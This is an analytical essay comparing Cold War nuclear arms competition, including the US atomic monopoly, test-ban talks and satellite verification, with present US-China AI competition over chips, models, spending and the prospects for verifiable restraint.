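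Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, recalled that at one time in the 1960s the United States expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The Americans had meanwhile fitted many missiles with several separately aimed warheads each, partly to get through the defences they expected. Nitze thought the Soviet Union then gave up on the planned defences because they would not have stopped so many warheads.

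This is very close to the story that Wohlstetter rejected, though it also supports his point that one side's weapons can discourage the other from building. The Soviet Union first deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles, and some American intelligence projections put the total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Ten years at that rate would have added only 5,000, so at least some Americans still expected the worst.

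Paul C. Warnke, the former Pentagon official who compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill, used the same example in his 1975 reply. His grandson writes in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) that the elder Warnke did not challenge Wohlstetter's numbers. He thought seeking an advantage was pointless, because nuclear weapons only cancelled each other out, and that the two sides were caught in a "monkey see, monkey do" pattern. He wanted the United States to suspend many of its new weapons programmes and to keep holding back if the Soviet Union froze its own build-up.

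Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, later said of the Soviets, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." This is a good objection to expecting the Soviets to follow American restraint on their own, but a weaker one to Warnke's offer, which depended on a Soviet response. The United States had stopped increasing its number of missiles in the late 1960s, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to stop too, but it then began putting more warheads on its missiles, so Moscow had little reason to see the halt as restraint.

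### Domestic reasons to build

The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads, but tried to work out where the two sides did react to each other. He found some reaction in their total military effort, since a very large American increase would eventually raise Soviet spending, and much more in tactical details, such as how Soviet forces would deal with a particular American weapon. He found almost none in decisions about major weapons programmes, where the action-reaction model is supposed to work best.

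Part of the reason was that a major weapon took about ten years to develop, so a government that wanted to counter one had to guess what its rival would have a decade later. In the early 1980s Washington could not decide how to base its new MX missile, which left Soviet planners with nothing definite to counter. Domestic bargaining also shaped the weapons. The plan called for 200 MX missiles because the air force had compromised on that number with a senator who worried that the missiles would threaten Soviet silos.

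Gray thought the two countries behaved differently because their political systems worked differently. The Soviet Union followed five-year plans and wanted to keep its weapons designers and factories busy. Under Leonid Brezhnev, its military spending grew by about 4 percent a year, roughly in line with the economy. The United States spent heavily in response to political shocks, such as the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Afghanistan in 1979, rather than to new Soviet weapons. It then eased off until the next shock.

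Gray admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of why the Soviet Union built particular weapons. In *A Misleading Metaphor*, the War on the Rocks article against the term "arms race", Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) cite better evidence. Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War said the main cause of the build-up was the Military Industrial Commission, a powerful body that wanted steady work for the weapons industry and that political leaders barely controlled.

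Costlow and colleagues also describe two large studies that the American government kept secret at the time. A RAND study completed in 1973 found that the superpowers responded to each other slowly and only occasionally, in ways too varied for any general theory. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found that the two sides neither copied nor reacted closely to each other. Both findings fit Gray's account and are harder to dismiss than one strategist's reading of public sources.

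Costlow and colleagues are less persuasive about the present. They point out that China kept a small arsenal throughout the Cold War and began expanding it quickly only after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 percent. They attribute the change to Xi Jinping. The timing shows that China is not matching American warhead numbers, but it could still be responding to the United States. A Chinese planner might worry more about missile defences or accurate conventional weapons that could destroy a small arsenal.

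The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which also published Gray's paper, claims that the United States was never the lead cause of an action-reaction arms race. This is a much stronger claim than the finding that the two sides did not react closely to each other. But the Americans were the first to deploy multiple-warhead missiles on a large scale, and Nitze, a hawk, attributed that decision partly to a Soviet defence that hardly existed.

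The superpowers responded to each other, but slowly, and their responses often took a different form from the original threat. In Richardson's terms, a and b were probably above zero but too small to cause a runaway race, and g and h were large.

### How to tell reaction from domestic drive

The fact that two arsenals grow together is poor evidence that the rivals are reacting to each other. In the stable example, the rivals do react to each other, and their arsenals settle at 10 each. The arsenals would also settle at 10 if neither rival reacted but each had twice the domestic pressure, with g and h at 20. An outsider who knew only the size of the arsenals could not tell the two cases apart.

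*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974), by Jennings, an American colonel, has this limit. Jennings counted a period as a race if one side's arms grew by at least 5 percent a year for three years and the other's rose within about a year, with extra time allowed for developing weapons. By this definition, there was an intense race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. But both countries might have been responding to the Korean War in the first period, and he did not try to explain the causes. His result for the 1960s does not contradict Wohlstetter's, because he counted all military spending and troops, including half the extra American cost of the Vietnam War.

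We learn more when the two sides' spending diverges than when it moves together. Jennings found that Soviet spending did not follow American spending down after 1968, which suggests that the Soviet build-up had strong causes of its own. The best evidence would come from a change in one side's build-up caused by something unrelated to the other side, such as a budget crisis or a new president. If the rival then changed course after a plausible delay, it was probably reacting; otherwise, it probably was not.

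Researchers also need to know when a government decided to build a weapon, since deployment may come ten years later. Records from the time help if they show what officials feared, though officials also cite foreign threats to win funding for projects they already wanted. The design can also be a clue. Extra warheads could be meant to overwhelm a missile defence, while a missile that replaces an old one on schedule may have been built more to keep its factory in work.

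### China's 2017 plan

Richardson's model has two players, but a model of AI competition needs at least four, because the companies in each country make many of the decisions. An American company may hurry to keep up with another American company, or a government may respond to something a foreign company did, and neither would be an arms race between states.

China's 2017 plan was partly a response to foreign progress. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by a Google-owned British company, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The White House published a national plan for AI research that October. The Chinese plan, released nine months later, described AI as a new focus of international competition and noted that other leading countries had made it a major strategy. But it also presented AI as a source of growth for a slowing economy, a reason to develop AI that the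 government would have had without any rival.

The plan alarmed Washington, and Congress responded in 2018 by creating the commission that Eric Schmidt led. Funding followed slowly, and the Pentagon's request for AI was still only about $800 million in 2021. The most important technical step of the period came from Google, which published the design behind modern language models a month before the plan came out, so it was not a response to the plan.

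### The chip controls

The American controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of a state acting against another state, but they do not fit the usual picture of an arms race, because the United States was trying to slow China rather than build more itself. In Richardson's equations, the controls raise n, the cost to China of each further step, and may also raise h, China's grievance.

Suppose that China is the second country in the stable example and that the controls raise n from 2 to 3. China then settles at 6 instead of 10, and the United States settles at 8 because it has less to react to. But if the controls also double h from 10 to 20, both countries return to 10. The numbers are invented, but they show how a policy that makes a rival's work harder can still fail to slow the rival down.

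China's government retaliated against US chip controls through trade. In July 2023 it announced restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States a day after Washington extended its controls. This kind of retaliation can continue without either country building more AI.

The effect on China's own chip industry is harder to judge. A state fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The amount rose by 47 percent from the first round to the second and by 69 percent from the second to the third, which suggests that the controls mattered. But China was paying for chip factories long before 2022. The 2019 round also followed American restrictions on Huawei, so even the earlier increase did not have purely domestic causes.

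Washington and Nvidia, an American company, also reacted to each other. Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell in China under the 2022 rules. The government banned those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed even weaker ones. Nvidia was responding to its customers and its own government rather than to a Chinese threat.

The Trump administration's 2025 decision to ease the controls and let Nvidia resume some sales to China was a small test of whether restraint works. Afterwards, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chips. China may have wanted its own chips for domestic reasons all along, or the earlier controls may have convinced it that it could not rely on American suppliers. If the second explanation is right, China had been reacting to the United States, but easing the controls did not undo that reaction.

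### DeepSeek's release

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, built its R1 model mostly in response to OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier. American chip controls influenced how DeepSeek built the model, because a company short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently.

The dates do not support the idea that R1, which American politicians called a Sputnik moment, set off the policies that followed. R1 came out on 20 January 2025. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A project of that size takes more than a day to arrange. On 23 January, before the fall in Nvidia's share price that made R1 famous, Trump signed the order that led to the AI Action Plan. R1 may well have affected the wording of the plan, which took another six months, but the administration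 was already committed to racing.

The companies reacted faster. Sam Altman wrote within days that OpenAI would bring some releases forward and that it was invigorating to have a new competitor. Investors, however, at first sold Nvidia shares because they thought companies would need fewer chips.

These reactions took days or months, whereas the Cold War reactions Gray studied took years. His argument that long development times prevent close reactions therefore does not apply to AI models, though it still applies to chip factories and power stations. Companies in the two countries may already respond to each other more closely than the superpowers ever did in their weapons programmes.

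### The spending of 2025 and 2026

Most of the money for AI has come from companies. In early January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. That is about six times what the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Microsoft wanted to serve its customers and keep up with Google and Amazon, whatever China did.

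The Chinese company Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had released its R1 model a month earlier, so the rival that had most recently impressed Alibaba's customers was Chinese. American competition may also have contributed, but the timing can be explained without it.

Government spending is catching up. If the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems had grown only as fast as the total defence request, it would have been about $19 billion for 2027. The actual request for AI alone was more than twice that, so a general increase in defence spending does not explain it. Fear of China is a likely reason, but the Pentagon could also be catching up with technology that companies have made useful. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to know which Chinese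 military programmes American officials had in mind, and whether China's military budget for AI changed afterwards. China does not publish figures that would settle this.

Budgets may also not show a government's main response. If Congress or a state legislature drops a safety rule for fear of losing to China, it is reacting to a rival but spending almost nothing. Researchers looking for such reactions in AI should therefore study rejected laws as well as spending.

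The evidence so far that the two governments react to each other is strongest for trade restrictions and political arguments. It is much weaker for computing power and models, which companies build mainly for customers and to keep up with other companies, sometimes foreign ones. This could change if governments pay for a larger share of this work.

### What restraint could achieve

In the stable example, each country settles at 10. If the first country instead holds itself to 6 and the second reacts with b at 1, the second settles at 8, so the first's restraint leads to some restraint by the second. If b is 0, the second settles at 5 whatever the first does.

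One country's restraint has the most effect where the race is worst. In the runaway example, if the first country stops at 6, the second stops growing at 22 because it no longer has a growing rival to respond to. One country can therefore end the spiral by itself, but it is then far behind, which will not appeal to a government that fears its rival gaining a decisive advantage.

If China's AI programme has mainly domestic causes, the United States cannot slow it by pausing or speed it up much by racing. Both Gray and Costlow et al. use the same argument to defend building more nuclear weapons. People who warn that American ambition will provoke China and people who hope that American restraint will calm it both have to show that China is reacting to the United States.

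If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are hurrying mostly because of each other rather than because of China, one American safety rule could slow all three without any of them falling behind the others. China would not have to agree first. The rule would not directly slow Alibaba or DeepSeek, which have their own customers to win.

An American slowdown in AI could also slow China for a reason unrelated to fear. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would have less to copy and might progress more slowly even if Beijing's plans did not change. This effect would shrink as Chinese companies produced more of the new ideas themselves.

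Warnke's proposal would be one way to test how much each side reacts to the other. The United States could take a limited and visible step, such as delaying one kind of military AI system, and keep holding back only if China did something comparable. If China did nothing, Americans would learn that China's programme probably has other causes. The test would delay the American system by a few months, and whether it is worth doing depends on how much a few months' lead matters.

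## Whether a lead would be decisive, and how long it would last

A few months' lead in AI could be worth a lot of money without being decisive. The obvious precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe.

### A small and clumsy arsenal

The early American nuclear arsenal was much weaker than people often assume. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter in a book on how non-nuclear states behave towards nuclear ones, lists 9 American warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those had to fly from bases abroad. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Typical misses were so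 wide that a Hiroshima-sized bomb would not have destroyed the target.

The Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions, while the main American combat forces in Germany amounted to two. Planners in Washington thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff received an estimate of the effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the estimate was that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 percent of its industry, but that morale would not collapse and the bombing might even unite the population. The United States could do terrible damage, but probably couldn't stop the Soviet Union from taking Western Europe.

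### What atomic diplomacy achieved

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, once told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov made dismissive jokes of his own, which American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes as his way of showing that the bomb would win Byrnes no concessions. In Eastern Europe, where the Red Army was already in place, communists had taken control of most governments by 1948.

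Stalin was more careful elsewhere. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands on Turkey and told French and Italian communists to work within coalition governments. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the bomb. But he had other reasons to avoid a fight, since the war had devastated his country and the American economy was several times larger.

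In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The timing is puzzling, because Stalin could have had his own bomb if he had waited little more than a year. But he chose an isolated place, made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when Western aircraft managed to supply the city. The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent the crisis, though it may have helped to keep it small. There is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

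Truman was reluctant to use the bomb. A CrimeReads account of his nuclear decisions suggests he put off deciding when the United States might use it because he did not want to think about it. That September he approved a policy of being ready to use it, but told his defense secretary he prayed he would never have to. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, said the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow.

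### The calls for preventive war

One way to preserve the American atomic monopoly was to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1947 an official board that had studied atomic tests at Bikini Atoll wanted the United States to revise its idea of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the proposal and sent it to the White House. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

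Some of the loudest calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

*NSC 68* gives several reasons for rejecting a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union. It says that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. It adds that many Americans and even more Europeans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that a tolerable international order would be hard to build afterwards. Although more bombs might have overcome the military objections, they would have strengthened the moral and political ones.

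### A forecast that was four years out

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In October 1946, analysts who later worked for the CIA predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found the same dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found them again in a paper written after the test, three days before Truman announced it.

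The July 1948 forecast, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, relied heavily on prewar surveys showing that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up richer ore elsewhere, and the analysts assumed that Western restrictions on equipment exports were working. They had also heard that the Soviet leadership was worried about slow progress.

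Better evidence came from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and this much could help produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for that, and kept their forecast.

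They also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviet Union could learn from it. Soviet scientists had spies' reports, published American material and captured German experts, and they knew that a bomb would work. As late as 1950, the CIA's analysts believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped Moscow at all. The first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the website Lynceans.

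This precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who expects chip controls to guarantee a long American lead. The comparison is imperfect, since low-grade uranium ore can still be used, while an advanced chip factory is much harder to replace. But the analysts mistakenly treated one scarce material as a limit on the whole project, and DeepSeek surprised many Americans in much the same way.

### Two readings of the monopoly

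One reading of this history is that a monopoly on a terrible weapon gives its owner little usable power. The bomb was too destructive for most disputes, and Stalin could guess that Truman would not use it over the government of Poland. Another reading is that this monopoly was too weak and too short for us to learn anything from it. Truman never had a large arsenal to threaten the Soviet Union with while it had no bomb of its own.

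Later events give some support to the first reading. The United States had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955, but it did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising the following year. It also lost in Vietnam to an enemy with no nuclear weapons. Neither case is a clean test, because the Soviet Union could retaliate by 1956 and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed friends.

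Even if the first reading is right about bombs, it may not apply to AI. Truman hesitated partly because using the bomb meant killing enormous numbers of civilians. A government with a far better AI system might be able to disable a rival's networks without killing many people directly, and would have fewer scruples about doing so. The second reading applies more easily to AI, because a lead of any kind takes time to turn into working weapons, trained crews and plans. The Americans had not fully done this after three years.

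### How large the AI gap is

Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 are much less than four years, but they measure different things. The annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

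| Measure | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena score | Best American and best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 points (2.7%) |
| Arena score | Best closed and best open model | March 2026 | 3.3% |
| Epoch index | American frontier and Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch index | Closed frontier and open models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |

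The Arena comparison is between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and a ByteDance model with 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The percentage difference between the scores means little, because they work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and its best Chinese rival fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026), so people would have preferred GPT-4's answer about 85 percent of the time.

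Stanford HAI (2026) concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", which fairly describes what ordinary users would notice. But two models that both write good cover letters can differ greatly at finding flaws in software, so Arena votes are weak evidence about military or scientific uses.

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, open models, which anyone can download and run, lag by four months. This second figure is not a measure of China's lag, because although Chinese companies have released many of the best open models, some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. In Stanford's figures for March 2026, the best open model was further behind the leader than the best Chinese model was, so the best Chinese model must have been closed. The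 gap between open and closed models had also grown since August 2024, when it was 0.5 percent, although China was much closer to the United States than it had been in 2023.

Even a lag in months depends on how one counts. In an invented example, the leader releases a model that scores 140 in January and another that scores 150 in July, and its rival reaches 145 in October. The rival's lag is nine months if counted from the January model, which it has beaten, and three if counted from the July model, which it has not. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw smooth lines through both sides' results and measure the gap between the lines, which here is six months. The method can also change Epoch's result. Epoch finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate the eight points between closed and open models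 would take almost seven months to gain, not four.

These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released and how many copies of a model a country can run. The United States' lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in model quality. The gap may also be wider in cyberattacks, if Anthropic was right that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos.

### Whether a small lead could grow

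People who think a few months could be decisive usually expect the leader to pull away as AI speeds up AI research. An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a company needs 12 months for its next big improvement, and every improvement doubles the speed of its research. If each improvement takes the same amount of work, the second needs six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks. The leader finishes the fourth after 22.5 months. A rival that started seven months later and works the same way has finished only the first by then. The leader's research is now 16 times as fast as it was at the start, and the rival's is only twice as fast.

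If each improvement instead takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed only makes up for the extra difficulty, so every improvement takes 12 months and the rival never falls more than one improvement behind. If each takes three times as much work, progress slows down, with the second improvement taking 18 months and the third 27.

The rival remains seven months behind in all three cases, but the amount the leader can do in seven months differs. Scarce chips and slow experiments could also halt progress in the fastest case well before the leader's advantage became decisive. Copying could keep the advantage from becoming decisive too, as happened with the Soviet bomb. A company could make copying harder by keeping its best models for its own research, but it would give up revenue and still have to worry about spies.

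AI agents have begun to help build their successors, so the process has started in a weak sense. But the share of the work they do is poor evidence that progress is accelerating, because in the second case above, AI speeds up research more with every improvement, yet the pace of progress never changes. The test is whether better models are arriving faster than before.

The best evidence from outside the companies suggests that AI models are improving quickly but at a steady rate. Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. It has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. Progress did accelerate, but this came with a new type of model, and a self-reinforcing process should have made the line curve upwards since then. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one point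 on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at 140 as at 160, and a company's unreleased models could be further ahead.

At the current rate, a seven-month lead equals about eight points, which Epoch compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many customers would pay for the better model, but it is hard to see how a government could use such a difference to dictate terms to a nuclear power.

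### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can do

A country with a much larger lead would still have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent, through either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. James Fearon explains in the volume by Kreps and colleagues why he doubts that AI could provide either.

The first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads and destroy them all at about the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one survives is still about 63 percent. Nobody could rehearse such an attack against a real enemy, so a leader would also have to trust the 99 percent figure without a full test.

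The attempts might not be independent, which is the best reason to worry about AI here. A system that discovered how to track one submarine could probably track others of the same kind. But Fearon suggests that the defender could respond by using decoys, disconnecting weapons from computer networks, and sending orders with randomly generated codes printed on paper. Even a superintelligence could not predict a route that a commander chose by flipping a coin. Governments could also hide missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships.

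The Modern War Institute similarly expects AI to help those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them. AI might detect tiny changes in water temperature above a submarine, but it could also guide underwater drones that imitate one, or insert false images into a satellite feed. Any advantage might be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because missiles are not the only way to deliver a bomb. A country that feared its missiles would fail could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but adds that people might then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

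If Fearon is right, even an enormous economic lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He thinks a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

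A nuclear deterrent does not protect everything a country values, however. A lead in AI could still decide a war against a country without nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks better targeting might help China in an attack on Taiwan. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then broke up while it still had tens of thousands of warheads. The United States won the Cold War without disarming it, which suggests that a country could gain a great deal from a lead in AI even if that lead was never decisive.

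### The danger of expecting a decisive lead

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same volume, warns that a government that expects to lose its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Sarah Kreps concludes from this danger that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the riskiest time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to building AGI, and that such a race would shorten it. Brundage disagrees, because he expects more speed to mean less care over safety. Kreps has a good point about uncertainty, but racing countries have strong reasons to hide what they can do, so it would be difficult to get the speed without the secrecy.

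The uncertainty could easily be worse than it was in 1949. American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the Soviet atomic test, yet some senior officials still refused to believe the test had happened. The Modern War Institute points out that a new AI system would leave no comparable trace in the air.

China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, so an attacker would have fewer targets to find. The safest response would be to add submarines, mobile missiles and decoys, which would make a first strike harder without China attacking anyone. But Fearon expects such measures to bring costs and dangers, and officials in Washington might think the new missiles meant China was preparing for war.

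## Whether rivals can verify restraint and stop together

The United States and the Soviet Union misread each other's preparations for decades but still agreed to limit their weapons. Seventeen years passed between the first American proposal and a treaty on nuclear testing, and another nine before they agreed to limit missiles. The limits they could agree on depended heavily on what each government could see of the other's weapons without asking permission.

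### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan grew out of a March 1946 report for the State Department, much of which Oppenheimer wrote. Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, since a country with its own uranium plants could secretly divert material to bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Any national plant would then break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

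Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, that countries first ban and destroy their bombs and then discuss controls.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The United States also tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and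 the plan never took effect.

A cleverer plan would probably have failed too, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. But the same dispute over who goes first would arise in any AI agreement that asked the leading country to give up its lead or the trailing country to stop catching up.

### The moratorium and the test ban

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. It was the first time the nuclear powers had stopped something together, and they did it without a treaty or inspections. The pause lasted almost three years, although France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

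On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with a large series that it must have been preparing for months. One of the tests, at about 50 megatons, was the largest man-made explosion ever. The Americans resumed underground tests within two weeks but were not ready for a major series in the atmosphere until the following April. So an unverified pause can hold for years, but a side that secretly prepares to end it gets a head start. The Soviet head start was only months long and did not bring a lasting advantage.

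The negotiators' main difficulty was underground testing. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect the radioactive dust and pressure waves from an explosion in the air, but an underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides meeting in Geneva concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. American scientists soon found that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought, and that a bomb set off in a large cavity would shake the ground far less.

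The Americans wanted to send inspectors to settle doubtful cases. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, and for a time they had a good reason to keep inspectors out, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans feared.

The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections between three and seven, so they left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty provides for no inspections, since each country could check for other kinds of tests with its own instruments. It greatly reduced fallout.

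### What satellites could count

In August 1960 an American satellite dropped a capsule of film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy flights put together. Soviet satellites followed in 1962. Missile silos take a long time to dig, and submarines are hard to hide in a shipyard, so by the end of the decade each government could count most of the other's launchers without needing the other's consent.

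The 1972 agreements legitimized this surveillance. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a euphemism that covered spy satellites, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. A standing commission handled complaints.

The agreements limited launchers because satellites could count them but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. A second agreement, in 1979, included a rule for counting missiles with several warheads. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The US Senate never approved the agreement, but assuming the worst was a sensible way to deal with something inspectors could not see.

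This kind of verification caught at least one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989.

The record is much worse for weapons that satellites could not see. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret programme, partly inside civilian research institutes. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves customers, just as a laboratory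 that makes germ weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

### Arms control as a way to compete

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) and John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) show that American officials also used these agreements to compete, whereas an older view treats them as a pause in competition. The Soviet Union was adding more than 200 intercontinental missiles a year in the late 1960s, and Congress was unwilling to pay for more American ones. President Nixon's missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. A freeze on launchers therefore stopped the Soviet Union where it was gaining and required the United States to give up little. It left the Americans free to compete in accuracy and multiple warheads, where they were ahead.

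Soviet leaders got something similar. The limits on missile defence held back a technology in which they feared American superiority. The Soviets also replaced many of their missiles with much larger ones. The 1972 freeze restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides never agreed on what counted as heavy.

This revisionist account suggests that two governments can sign a useful limit while each is trying to win, which makes agreement on AI look more likely in one way. But each will try to keep its own strengths out of the agreement. On Colin Kahl's figures, a freeze on AI computing power would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, which China has no reason to accept. An equal ceiling at China's present level would make the United States give up six-sevenths of its computing power. In 1972 the superpowers could balance the Soviet lead in launchers against the American lead in warheads.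 China might similarly accept less computing power if the United States loosened its chip controls, but looser controls would soon give China more computing power.

A limit on quantity could also shift AI competition towards quality, as it did with missiles. Companies that could not build larger data centres would have more reason to look for better training methods, which are harder for outsiders to see.

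### What inspectors could count in AI

The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Algorithms are even harder to track, because a researcher can carry them in her head.

Training such a model is much more visible. One of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the building under construction, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation. They cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as they could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

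Inspectors would do better to count the chips themselves, since only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced ones. They could start at those factories, as nuclear inspectors start with uranium. But many chips have already gone missing. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, and would have to let foreign inspectors into its factories to count them.

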